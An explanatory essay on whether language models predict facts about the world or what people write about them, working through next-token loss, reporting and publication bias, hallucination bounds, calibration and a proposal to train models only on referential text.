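# Language models as predictors of the world and as predictors of human judgement

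## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose a doctor's report says that a hospital patient became confused and developed tremors on the third day, then breaks off at "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". (Ammonia is a waste product that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and too much can cause confusion.) If the model puts most of its probability on "elevated", has it predicted the state of the patient's blood or what the doctor typed?

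The example comes from an online question-and-answer page, *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, which argues that the model has to predict facts about the patient, not just the doctor's writing. The doctor only needed to copy out the laboratory result, but the model has to guess it before seeing it, so its task is harder. In the page's example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent, "normal" 20 per cent and various other words the remaining 10. The next word is "normal", so training adjusts every adjustable number in the model to give slightly more weight to whatever favoured "normal". Familiarity with medical prose is enough to narrow the choice to those two words, but choosing well between them takes some understanding of medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes much the same argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, borrowing Ilya Sutskever's image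 of text as the shadow of the processes that caused it.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that language models predict what people write. When somebody enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong", the question, on his account, is which words tend to follow those words in public text. He gives two other examples: "Twinkle twinkle", which leads to "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, which leads to "the Shire". A person sees a fact about the Moon, a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, but the model does the same thing each time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a similar claim in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, saying that models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

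Both positions could be true of the same model, because Shanahan describes the task and the ammonia argument concerns what a model would have to learn to do that task well. Even if both are true, they don't settle how much a reader can conclude about the patient from the word "elevated".

### How developers make a language model

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the core task as taking a sequence of tokens and producing a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

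A model's corpus is the collection of text that developers train it on. In next-token training, the model gives its probabilities for the next token at some point in the corpus, and the training program compares them with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights. Weights (or parameters) are the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the ideal for this process as the frequency of a given sequence of words among all passages of the same length in everything that people have written in the language. This frequency doesn't depend on whether the words are true, so a false sentence can have a high frequency if people write it often.

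Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own, so its Olmo models are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main run of next-token training, called pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and after that, in a shorter stage, on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Shanahan points out that such a model is not a conversational partner, but a developer can get an answer from it by writing the opening of a script in which a user questions a knowledgeable machine, so that an answer is the most likely next line.

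Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues use example answers for the model to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward, often from an automatic check, strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, which is under one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the smaller model. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. The two stages also overlap, because the Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the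 base model's training data.

### The case for training on referential text

*The Case for Language Models Trained on Referential Text*, an undated essay by a pseudonymous writer, starts from the premise that if a model learns the frequencies of what people write, then what they write and why they write it matter a good deal. Its opening example is a model that refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another. The writer takes this as a sign that the model's apparent judgement is a reaction to surface phrasing.

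The essay presents a thought experiment about a society without law, in which a model whose corpus was full of courts and police receives further training on 10,000 novels that never mention law. According to the essay, the model's everyday advice would no longer warn people about jail and would instead ask whether others consent, although unusual prompts could still bring out the legal vocabulary. The thought experiment is meant to show that a model's outlook comes from its text, and that a fairly small amount of new text can replace that outlook.

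Current models get their outlook mostly from the internet, which the essay regards as a category mistake. Writing stays visible online because it drew attention, showed which group its writer belonged to, ranked well in search or said something in a satisfying way. None of this selects for accuracy. People under these pressures write with others' approval in mind, and a model that learns from them learns to predict "what people say about the world" instead of learning to describe it. The essay argues that human ratings in post-training make matters worse, because the raters live in the same environment and reward fluency and confidence.

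The essay's remedy is referential text, which is writing that tries to describe things outside the writer and can be tested against them. Its examples include a craft manual from before the digital age, a letter that follows the course of an illness, and a scientific paper with experimental results. Someone who follows a bad manual will make a bad chair, whatever the manual's reputation. Training a small model only on such writing produces one that "predicts phenomena rather than judgment". Starting from scratch is preferable because later training cannot fully remove what a model has already absorbed.

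The essay reports no experiment. Its writer has not trained such a model or compared one with anything, and the 10,000 novels are hypothetical, although the essay describes their effect as if it had been observed. The essay also makes its claim in two forms. The careful one is that referential text is "not a guarantee of accuracy" but a precondition for accuracy to be a meaningful goal. The closing paragraphs make the much stronger claim that the model's outputs are "anchored to a describable, verifiable reality".

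Exam results pose some difficulty even for the careful version of the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, and their developers did not restrict them to craft manuals and letters. A defender of the essay could reply that an exam key records what qualified people say, so a good simulator of expert consensus would also pass. That reply is fair, but it shows that the claim is hard to test with questions whose answers experts have already written down.

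The premise about the internet is half right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the composition of the corpus behind an earlier Olmo model, in which a single collection of web pages supplies 3.71 trillion tokens from 2.95 billion documents. But "web page" describes where a text came from, not what sort of text it is, and covers both repair guides and arguments about celebrities. The same corpus contains 12.2 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, at least six times the total amount of text the essay calls for. Ettinger and colleagues also collected science-focused PDFs, and the longer ones alone come to 640 billion tokens. Current models therefore already learn from a great deal of outward-pointing text, whereas the essay proposes that they learn only from such text.

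The essay's figure of one to two billion tokens is also somewhat doubtful. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) followed it, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. By that rule, the essay's corpus suits a model with 50 to 100 million parameters, but the essay describes one with hundreds of millions to a few billion. The rule concerns efficiency, so it doesn't prove that the smaller corpus would fail. But the essay offers no evidence for its figure. It also gives the same figure earlier for the size of the 10,000 novels, which only have to shift a model that has already learned English and much else, and training a model from scratch is a bigger job.

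### Events, and people who say things about them

The terms in "phenomena rather than judgment" need definitions before anyone can test the claim. A phenomenon, here, is something that is the case or happens regardless of what anyone thinks of it, such as a patient's ammonia level. A judgement is what a person holds, says or would say about something. It can concern a fact ("her ammonia is probably high") or a value ("she should have gone to intensive care yesterday").

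A speaker can also either describe a judgement or endorse it. "The consultant thinks she needs intensive care" is a description. It attributes the judgement to the consultant and leaves open whether the consultant is right, so it can be accurate even if the judgement is wrong. "She needs intensive care" is an endorsement, because the speaker puts the judgement forward as their own.

Judgements are themselves phenomena, so the essay's phrase does not sort subject matter into two separate kinds. It is a fact about the world that the consultant thinks this, or that 60 per cent of a country's voters favour some policy, and a model can predict such facts well or badly. The useful contrast is between two propositions, p and *someone says that p*. For the hospital report, p is "the ammonia level is elevated", and its partner is "the doctor writes that the ammonia level is elevated".

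Elementary probability connects the two. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true:

P(says p) = P(says p | p) × P(p) + P(says p | not p) × P(not p)

Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of patients like this one have raised ammonia. A careful doctor writes "elevated" for 99 per cent of the patients who have it and for 1 per cent of those who don't. The word then appears in 69.6 per cent of that doctor's reports, so the probability of reading "elevated" is nearly the same as the probability that the patient has raised ammonia. A careless doctor pastes in an old paragraph and writes "elevated" in 90 per cent of reports, regardless of the laboratory result. The best possible predictor of the careless doctor's text gives "elevated" a probability of 90 per cent, which is correct for the text but 20 percentage points above the true rate of raised ammonia.

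The essay is right that text by people who check carefully brings the two probabilities closer together, but they remain two probabilities, and training only compares the model with the writing. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets out a model of communication that helps to show why. A situation shapes what a speaker means, and the speaker encodes that meaning in an utterance. The situation includes the topic, who is talking to whom, and what they want, so a doctor worried about a lawsuit may describe the same blood test differently from one who isn't. The corpus contains only the utterances, and a model has to infer anything earlier in the chain from them.

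Rewording a prompt can change which phrase a model finds most probable, even when the information in the prompt stays the same. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt might produce probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the two phrases, and a rewording with exactly the same information might produce 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times. Because this total is only the probability of urgent language, Dixon proposes fitting a further conversion on cases with known reference probabilities. In his example, it converts the 0.60 into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's state is urgent. "Words are measurements, not scientific states", he writes, and like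 thermometer readings, they are useful once calibrated.

### Where the claim could break

Getting from "train it on referential text" to "it predicts phenomena" takes several steps, and the claim can fail at any of them.

- The text itself. Factual writing records what somebody observed and thought worth writing down. If nobody measured the ammonia, there is no sentence about it for a model to learn from.
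- The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. It depends on the token in the corpus. If the doctor typed "normal" by mistake, then "normal" is the correct answer as far as training is concerned.
- The internal representation, meaning whatever the model computes on the way to its probabilities. The title *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* captures why this needs separate study: the task that people train a system on does not settle what goes on inside it. The model might contain an estimate of the patient's ammonia, or only an estimate of what doctors write in such cases, or some mixture that nobody has a good name for.
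- The labels. Ordinary text seldom marks which sentences are somebody's claim and which are direct observations, and a model might do better if it did, which is the idea behind the proposal from the research organisation LawZero that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.
- The later training. Once human ratings or automatic checks decide which answers the model gives more often, the frequencies in the original corpus are no longer the only thing shaping its words, and a rater who likes a confident answer may never see the blood test.
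- The reading. An assistant that replies "her ammonia is probably elevated" has produced a sentence in the form of an endorsement. The person at the screen has to decide whether to take it as a forecast about the patient or as a good guess at what a doctor would put in the notes.

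## What next-token training rewards

In next-token training, the penalty at each point in the corpus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the hospital example, that token was "normal", which the model gave a probability of 20 per cent, so the penalty was −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.32 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). If the next token had been "elevated", which the model gave 70 per cent, the penalty would have been about 0.51 bits. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is the average penalty over the corpus.

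### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that one context occurs many times in a corpus. Let p(y) be the share of those occurrences in which token y comes next, and let q(y) be the model's probability for y. The average penalty after this context is

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where Σ means a sum over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) gives

L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

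The sum with only p in it is the entropy of the corpus at this point, which measures how varied the continuations are. Training cannot change it because it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the corpus, which can't be negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, so Σ p(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] is at most Σ [q(y) − p(y)], which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when q(y) equals p(y) for every token. The best model therefore reproduces the corpus's frequencies, a result that *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) also relies on.

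The same paper gives a formula for the adjustment after a single token. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to these scores is the model's probability for each token, with 1 subtracted for the token that occurred. In the hospital example, the gradient is +0.70 for "elevated" and −0.80 for "normal". Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the score for "elevated" falls and the score for "normal" rises. The formula does not depend on whether the report is true.

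Next-token training treats opinions the same way as facts. After "The capital of France is", nearly every writer continues with "Paris", so the entropy of the next word is close to zero. After "The most beautiful city in France is", writers disagree, so the best model spreads its probability over several cities. Entropy only measures how much writers agree. It is as low for a mistake that everybody repeats as for a well-known fact, and it can be as high for a factual question that divides writers as for a question of taste.

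Most long contexts occur only once, so a model that reproduced their literal frequencies would only have memorised the corpus. A useful model has to estimate what would follow similar contexts in text it has not seen. In *The Need for an External Observer*, Corielli (2026) therefore distinguishes what a trained model has learned from the ideal text-only probabilities, which a predictor with unlimited data and capacity would reach. He distinguishes both from the probabilities available to someone who also knows the circumstances behind the text, such as the facts, the writer's aims and the institution the writer works for. The ideal text-only predictor is worth studying because more data and a larger model will not fix any faults it has.

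The objective covers whole documents as well as single tokens. The probability of a document is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token penalties add up to the document's penalty. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that training on the next token can produce long passages that are indistinguishable from the training distribution. This is a strong result, but it concerns only resemblance to the corpus, so it would apply to astrology columns as well as to medical reports.

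### The world and the author

The probability of a text depends on what has happened and on who is writing about it. The rules of probability give an exact way to write this down:

P(text | context) = Σ P(world, author | context) × P(text | world, author, context)

Here the sum runs over every possible state of the world and every kind of author.

P(world, author | context) is the probability, given the words so far, that the world is in a particular state and that a particular kind of author is describing it. The words are evidence about both. "Confusion and tremors" makes liver trouble more likely, while "serum" suggests that the author works in a hospital. The world and the author are in the same factor because they are often connected. A liver specialist writes about different patients than a family doctor does, and some patients never appear in a report.

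P(text | world, author, context) is the probability that this author would write these words in this context if the world were in that state. It depends on the author's honesty, skill, habits and reasons for writing. When a doctor copies out a laboratory result, the probability is close to 1 for the word that correctly describes the patient's blood. When a novelist writes about a blood test, the probability of each word doesn't depend on any real patient's blood.

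The careful doctor described earlier wrote "elevated" in 69.6 per cent of reports, and the careless one in 90 per cent. If the context leaves the two equally likely, the best prediction gives "elevated" a probability of 79.8 per cent. If the report also contains a paragraph obviously pasted from another patient's file, and this raises the probability of the careless doctor to 80 per cent, the best prediction rises to about 86 per cent, although the pasted paragraph contains no evidence about this patient's ammonia.

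*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) further divides the author's role into observing the world, forming beliefs about it, and deciding what to write according to the author's desires. Text probabilities match the probabilities of events if the author's beliefs match the world and the writing matches those beliefs. The proposal to train only on referential text is an attempt to select authors who meet both conditions, but it does not control which events those authors write about.

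### Ammonia in patients and in reports

Suppose 30 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have raised ammonia. Doctors find these cases more interesting, so they write up 90 per cent of them but only 20 per cent of the normal ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients. The last column shows the results if doctors also record the wrong ammonia result for 10 per cent of the written-up cases in each group.

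| Actual ammonia level | Patients | Written up | Recorded as "elevated", with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 300 | 270 | 243 |
| Normal | 700 | 140 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 410 | 257 |

With accurate recording, 270 of the 410 reports contain "elevated", so a perfect predictor of reports gives the word a probability of about 66 per cent. Every report is true, but this probability is more than twice the share of patients who have the condition, which is 30 per cent. With the recording errors, the probability falls to about 63 per cent (257/410). That is slightly closer to 30 per cent only because errors in both directions move any figure towards 50.

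Training would penalise a model for giving the figure for patients. On the accurate reports, a model that assigns "elevated" a probability of 66 per cent has an average loss of about 0.93 bits at this word, compared with about 1.32 bits for a model that assigns it 30 per cent.

Anyone who knows how often doctors write up each kind of case can recover the 300 and the 700 by dividing 270 by 0.9 and 140 by 0.2, but the reports do not contain those rates. Another hospital, where 66 per cent of patients had raised ammonia and doctors wrote up every case, would produce reports in the same proportions. An audit of all admissions would show the difference between the two hospitals. A model that had read such an audit might be able to give the right figure when asked about patients in general, but it would still have to use 66 per cent when predicting the next word of a report.

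The probability for the report and the probability for the patient coincide under three conditions:

- Authors record what happened faithfully. Wagner and Abend show that if the author has seen the outcome and always reports it, the probability of the words equals the probability of the event. They list several ways for this to fail: the author may be deceptive, may have observed badly, or may leave out something too obvious to mention, such as the yellow of a banana.
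- Whether a case gets written up has nothing to do with the outcome. If doctors wrote up half of the raised cases and half of the normal ones, the predictor would give 30 per cent.
- The person asking has a case like the ones in the reports. The figure of 66 per cent is right for a patient whose case a doctor chose to write up, but wrong for the next patient to come through the door with the same symptoms.

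The condition about selection only has to hold among cases with the same context, so it is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose that doctors write up patients who are confused, whatever their ammonia level, and that the reports mention the confusion. The reports then give the right probability of each ammonia level for confused patients, even though they misrepresent the ward as a whole. The more a report includes of what led the doctor to write it, the smaller the distortion. This helps the argument in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, whose hospital report gives the day of admission and the symptoms before the ammonia level. Better medical knowledge does improve a model's predictions there, but a model with perfect medical knowledge would still have to allow for what doctors choose to write up.

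Even a predictor with no distortion of this kind can be badly wrong about a particular case. In Corielli's example, a sequence of zeros and ones comes either from a source that always alternates or from a fair coin. Suppose the sequence has alternated so far and the ideal predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability to the alternating source. It then gives the digit that continues the pattern a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95 per cent. If the source is the coin, the correct probability is 50 per cent. Corielli calls this confidence "false authority" and proves that it can arise without any mistake in training.

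He also calculates how much outside evidence would help. Let γ be the probability that a signal, such as a search result or a laboratory reading, identifies the source correctly. A signal pointing to the coin makes the coin the more probable source only if γ exceeds the predictor's existing confidence in the alternating source, here 0.9. Such a signal lowers the probability of the alternating digit from 95 to about 85 per cent if γ = 0.8, and to about 66 per cent if γ = 0.95. Only a perfect signal lowers it to 50 per cent. The model must also have learned to treat the signal as evidence. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when the software picks a token, is no substitute because it causes more mistakes when the source does alternate.

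The phrase "false authority" overstates what Corielli's theorem shows. Across all the sequences for which the ideal predictor assigns 90 per cent probability to the alternating pattern, the alternating digit comes next 95 per cent of the time. The predictor is overconfident only in the cases that turn out to come from the coin, and a weather forecaster who had never read anyone's opinions would be overconfident in the same way before a freak storm. The ammonia figure is different, because a predictor that gives 66 per cent for every patient on the ward is wrong on average.

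### False statements from an accurate corpus

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that an accurate corpus does not guarantee accurate output. They assume that the corpus contains no false statements whatever, and prove a lower limit on how often a base model will produce them. (In this field, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood from a model.)

They begin by dividing all plausible strings of text into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. They then imagine a test made up half of strings from the corpus and half of random errors, in which the task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take this test. It classes a string as valid if its probability for the string is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues write err_iiv for the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for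 "Is-It-Valid") and err for the probability that a string the model generates is an error. Their result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of corpus strings above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because if the strings above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss.

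The bound comes from adding the two fractions of strings that the model misclassifies. The model classifies an error as valid when it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of errors it misclassifies is at most the total probability it gives them. The model also misclassifies corpus strings whose probability is at or below this threshold. Their share of the corpus is within δ of the total probability that the model gives to all strings at or below the threshold. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest. Errors above and below the threshold together have probability err, so the two misclassified fractions add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Because the test is half corpus strings and half errors, the sum of these fractions equals twice err_iiv, which gives the bound.

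No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model can only learn the date by reading it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how likely the next one is to be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because a model that writes as the corpus does will mention the birthdays of people it has never read about and can only guess the dates.

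The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples this is nearly 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed error rate falls from 20 per cent to about 8, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples the guaranteed rate is about 18 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, as birthdays are. Ammonia levels follow from how the liver works, so a model can learn something about a new patient from old ones.

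This result weakens the case for referential text. A register of births is almost entirely referential, yet a model trained on an accurate one would still invent dates of birth. The bound comes from fitting limited data well, so removing opinion from the corpus does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues do expect higher error rates when the corpus contains mistakes, because base models also reproduce those. A corpus of careful writing would help with these copied mistakes, although Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

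The theorem does not make the loss sensitive to truth, because the mathematician sorts the strings into valid ones and errors. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not use this division. According to *Innovation* (2026), it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the documents could produce it. If the source is Wikipedia, the framework would count a false statement in Wikipedia as a fact and a true statement missing from it as a hallucination.

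Hallucination is also avoidable in principle. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. But it would have a very high cross-entropy on ordinary documents, because most of their text is unlike the program's replies.

### Frequencies, best guesses and stated probabilities

People who ask a model a question usually want the right answer, not how often people write it. Wagner and Abend use "distribution estimation" for learning how often each text occurs and "response prediction" for giving one good answer. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but people write "heads" in 70 per cent of the sentences about it. A model of the text should give "heads" a probability of 70 per cent. A model that gets a point for each correct guess should always answer "heads", giving it 100 per cent, so neither model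 gives the coin's actual probability of landing heads.

In the ammonia reports, the best guess for the next word is "elevated", which is right 66 per cent of the time. For patients in general, the best guess is "normal", which is right 70 per cent of the time. So a confident answer based on a good estimate of the text can be wrong if the user meant to ask about patients in general.

The wording of a prompt can change which of the two tasks a model performs. Wagner and Abend compare a prompt containing only the words "The keys to the cabinet" with one that quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow. After the first prompt, the probability of "are" should match how often writers use it there. After the second, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy wrote in 2023 that a perfect model would give identical probabilities in both cases,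 and they compared models on that basis. Wagner and Abend reply that the difference between the two probabilities does not indicate a defect.

The same thing can happen in a base model if its corpus is full of predictions. Sports columnists who want to be right will nearly always pick a team with a 60 per cent chance of winning. A model that has learned perfectly from their columns will give that team's name a probability of almost 100 per cent. The columns seem to qualify as referential text, because they are about real matches and anyone can check them against the results.

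A model's probability for an answer is therefore not necessarily its confidence that the answer is true. Wagner and Abend apply this to studies that criticise assistants for hedging. If a model almost always gives the same date of birth for somebody but adds "not sure", the critics take this consistency as a sign of high internal confidence and conclude that the hedge doesn't match it. Wagner and Abend think the model is right to give its best guess every time, and they interpret "not sure" as a separate report that the guess may be wrong.

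OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, seem to go against Wagner and Abend's argument, but the results for the base model are probably compatible with it. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D were well calibrated. Answers to which it gave a probability of about 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning made the match worse. In most documents that include an exam question and its answer, somebody who knew the right answer supplied it. This is close to the case of faithful reporting, where the two probabilities should agree. The GPT-4 result is therefore good evidence about exam questions but weaker evidence about patients, for whom no answer key exists.

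Minority opinions raise a related problem. Wagner and Abend use a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80 per cent said that the Earth is round, 10 per cent said that it is flat and 10 per cent were not sure. A model that reproduced these proportions would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer an answer that describes the split, and they argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign a 10 per cent probability to a flat Earth just because 10 per cent of people believe in it. The survey is also a better guide to opinion than raw internet text, because pollsters weight their samples.

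Exams push models further towards best guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, which does not fit its formula). An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so a model does best by guessing only when it is confident enough.

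Wagner and Abend want the model to state the probability in its answer, for example "there is a 60 per cent chance of heads", which they call second-order prediction. This removes the incentive for a model that aims for accuracy to exaggerate, because the accurate answer is the probability itself. The abstract on the conference's website, headed *Position*, calls this the "only theoretically sound method". The version dated May 2026 leaves out "only" and makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because someone who knows how the reports came about can convert word probabilities into event probabilities, as the ammonia example shows.

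They concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated, although they cite evidence that these are better calibrated than token probabilities. They see this as a flaw in the models rather than the method, and one that further training can fix. But a stated probability is also text, so when a base model continues "The chance that her ammonia is raised is about", it still minimizes its loss by matching how often doctors write each figure there.

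## What factual writing records, and what models learn from it

The proposal to train only on referential text depends on a curator being able to find writing that records events without the writer's opinions. Even true sentences can misrepresent the world when writers choose which events to record, as in the ammonia reports.

### What people leave out

People tend to write down the unusual and omit what everybody knows, a tendency called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it in *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* using word counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also counted how often Knext, a program that extracts claims about the world from text, picked up each kind of claim.

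| Word or phrase | Occurrences in web text | Claims Knext extracted |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

The web counts distort how often things happen. Murder appears about four times as often as breathing, and inhaling nearly six times as often as exhaling. Phrases such as "inhaled steroids" probably account for some of the second gap, since these are counts of words and not of events. Knext extracted more claims about breathing than about murder, so extraction reversed the distortion for that pair. But in its output, lateness was over 2,000 times as common as punctuality, compared with about 15 times in the web counts.

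*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) traces the bias to efficiency and cooperation in communication. Readers already know that people breathe and gain nothing from being told, so careful and careless writers alike leave such facts out. The writer of a furniture manual warns about wood that splits, but doesn't mention that a finished chair stays where its owner puts it.

Some referential texts state the obvious because their readers don't know it yet. A physiology textbook gives the number of breaths a resting adult takes per minute, and a children's encyclopedia may well say that bananas are yellow. The essay's list of sources starts with textbooks, so its corpus might have less reporting bias than a collection of newspapers.

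Researchers have tested models for reporting bias by asking them about colours. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and found that the bias limited what text-only models could learn about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) compared models' answers with those judgements and with frequencies in Wikipedia. All the models matched the Wikipedia frequencies better than they matched people's judgements. Training on images as well as text helped, but making the models larger did not. However, *Event knowledge in large language models* cites work in which models' ability to generalise overcame the bias "to some extent". All of these models are far smaller than current ones, many of which also train on images, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is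 today.

Scientific papers, another of the essay's preferred sources, are also a selective record. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish an experiment that found an effect than one that didn't, a tendency called publication bias. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. They detect 80 of the 100 real effects and wrongly find an effect for 5 per cent of the other 900 ideas, which is 45. If journals publish all 125 positive results but only a fifth of the 875 negative ones, 42 per cent of the 300 published papers will report an effect, although only 12.5 per cent of the experiments found one.

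That percentage is distorted in the same way as the ammonia reports, but publication bias also has a worse effect. Of the 125 published effects, 45 are false alarms, so more than a third of the positive papers are wrong even though the researchers measured carefully and reported honestly. A curator who read all 300 papers would find no opinion to remove and could not tell which 45 to leave out.

### One sentence from a case report

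A writer's judgement also enters factual prose through the choice of words. Here is an invented sentence of the kind that medical case reports contain:

> A woman with known cirrhosis became mildly confused on day three; her ammonia was 95 µmol/L, consistent with hepatic encephalopathy, and clinicians should start lactulose early in such patients.

(Cirrhosis is scarring of the liver, hepatic encephalopathy is the confusion that a failing liver can cause, and lactulose is a syrup that lowers ammonia.)

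The author selected what to mention, giving the ammonia level but not whether the woman had taken a sleeping pill, which could also have confused her. The author also classified what happened. Another doctor might have called the same behaviour drowsiness, and the diagnosis "consistent with hepatic encephalopathy" depends on where the profession draws the line between this condition and others. The last clause is a recommendation based on weighing the benefit of early treatment against side effects such as diarrhoea, so it contains a value as well as a prediction.

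Probably only the number would be the same whoever wrote the sentence. A curator could delete the recommendation and keep a useful sentence, but deleting the diagnosis too would remove the connection between the number and the woman's confusion. Much medical knowledge consists of classifications like this one, so a corpus without judgements about facts would be a poor way to learn about patients. At most, a curator can reasonably aim to remove judgements that nobody could check.

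Even that requires people to agree on which sentences to remove. The usual measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two curators each mark 80 per cent of sentences as factual and agree on 80 per cent of all sentences. If they had marked sentences at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. Their agreement is therefore 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of about 0.38.

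This check is more important for the proposal in *The Case for Language Models Trained on Referential Text*. Its curators would identify suitable texts "by recognition rather than by rule", relying on their memory of a time when public language assumed a world independent of opinion. The essay calls the shrinking number of such people a "demographic deadline". Without a rule, the only way to find out whether the curators are all recognising the same thing is to have several of them sort the same texts separately, which the essay doesn't propose.

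### A model trained on science

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta came fairly close to running the essay's experiment, on a much larger scale. For *Galactica*, they trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of which came from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest was computer code, reference works and databases of things like proteins and chemical compounds. Filtered web pages made up one per cent. The team showed that a deliberately chosen corpus could produce a working model, which was the question they had set out to answer.

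The choice of text helped with technical knowledge. Galactica scored 68.2 per cent on a test of equations, compared with 49.0 per cent for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time. The choice of text also changed the attitudes the model picked up. One test pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one and counts how often a model assigns the more stereotyped one a higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50 per cent. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 scored 67.2, and Meta's earlier model OPT, which was trained on a lot of Reddit text, scored 69.5. Galactica was also much less likely to produce abusive text. These results support the essay's claim that a model gets its outlook from its sources.

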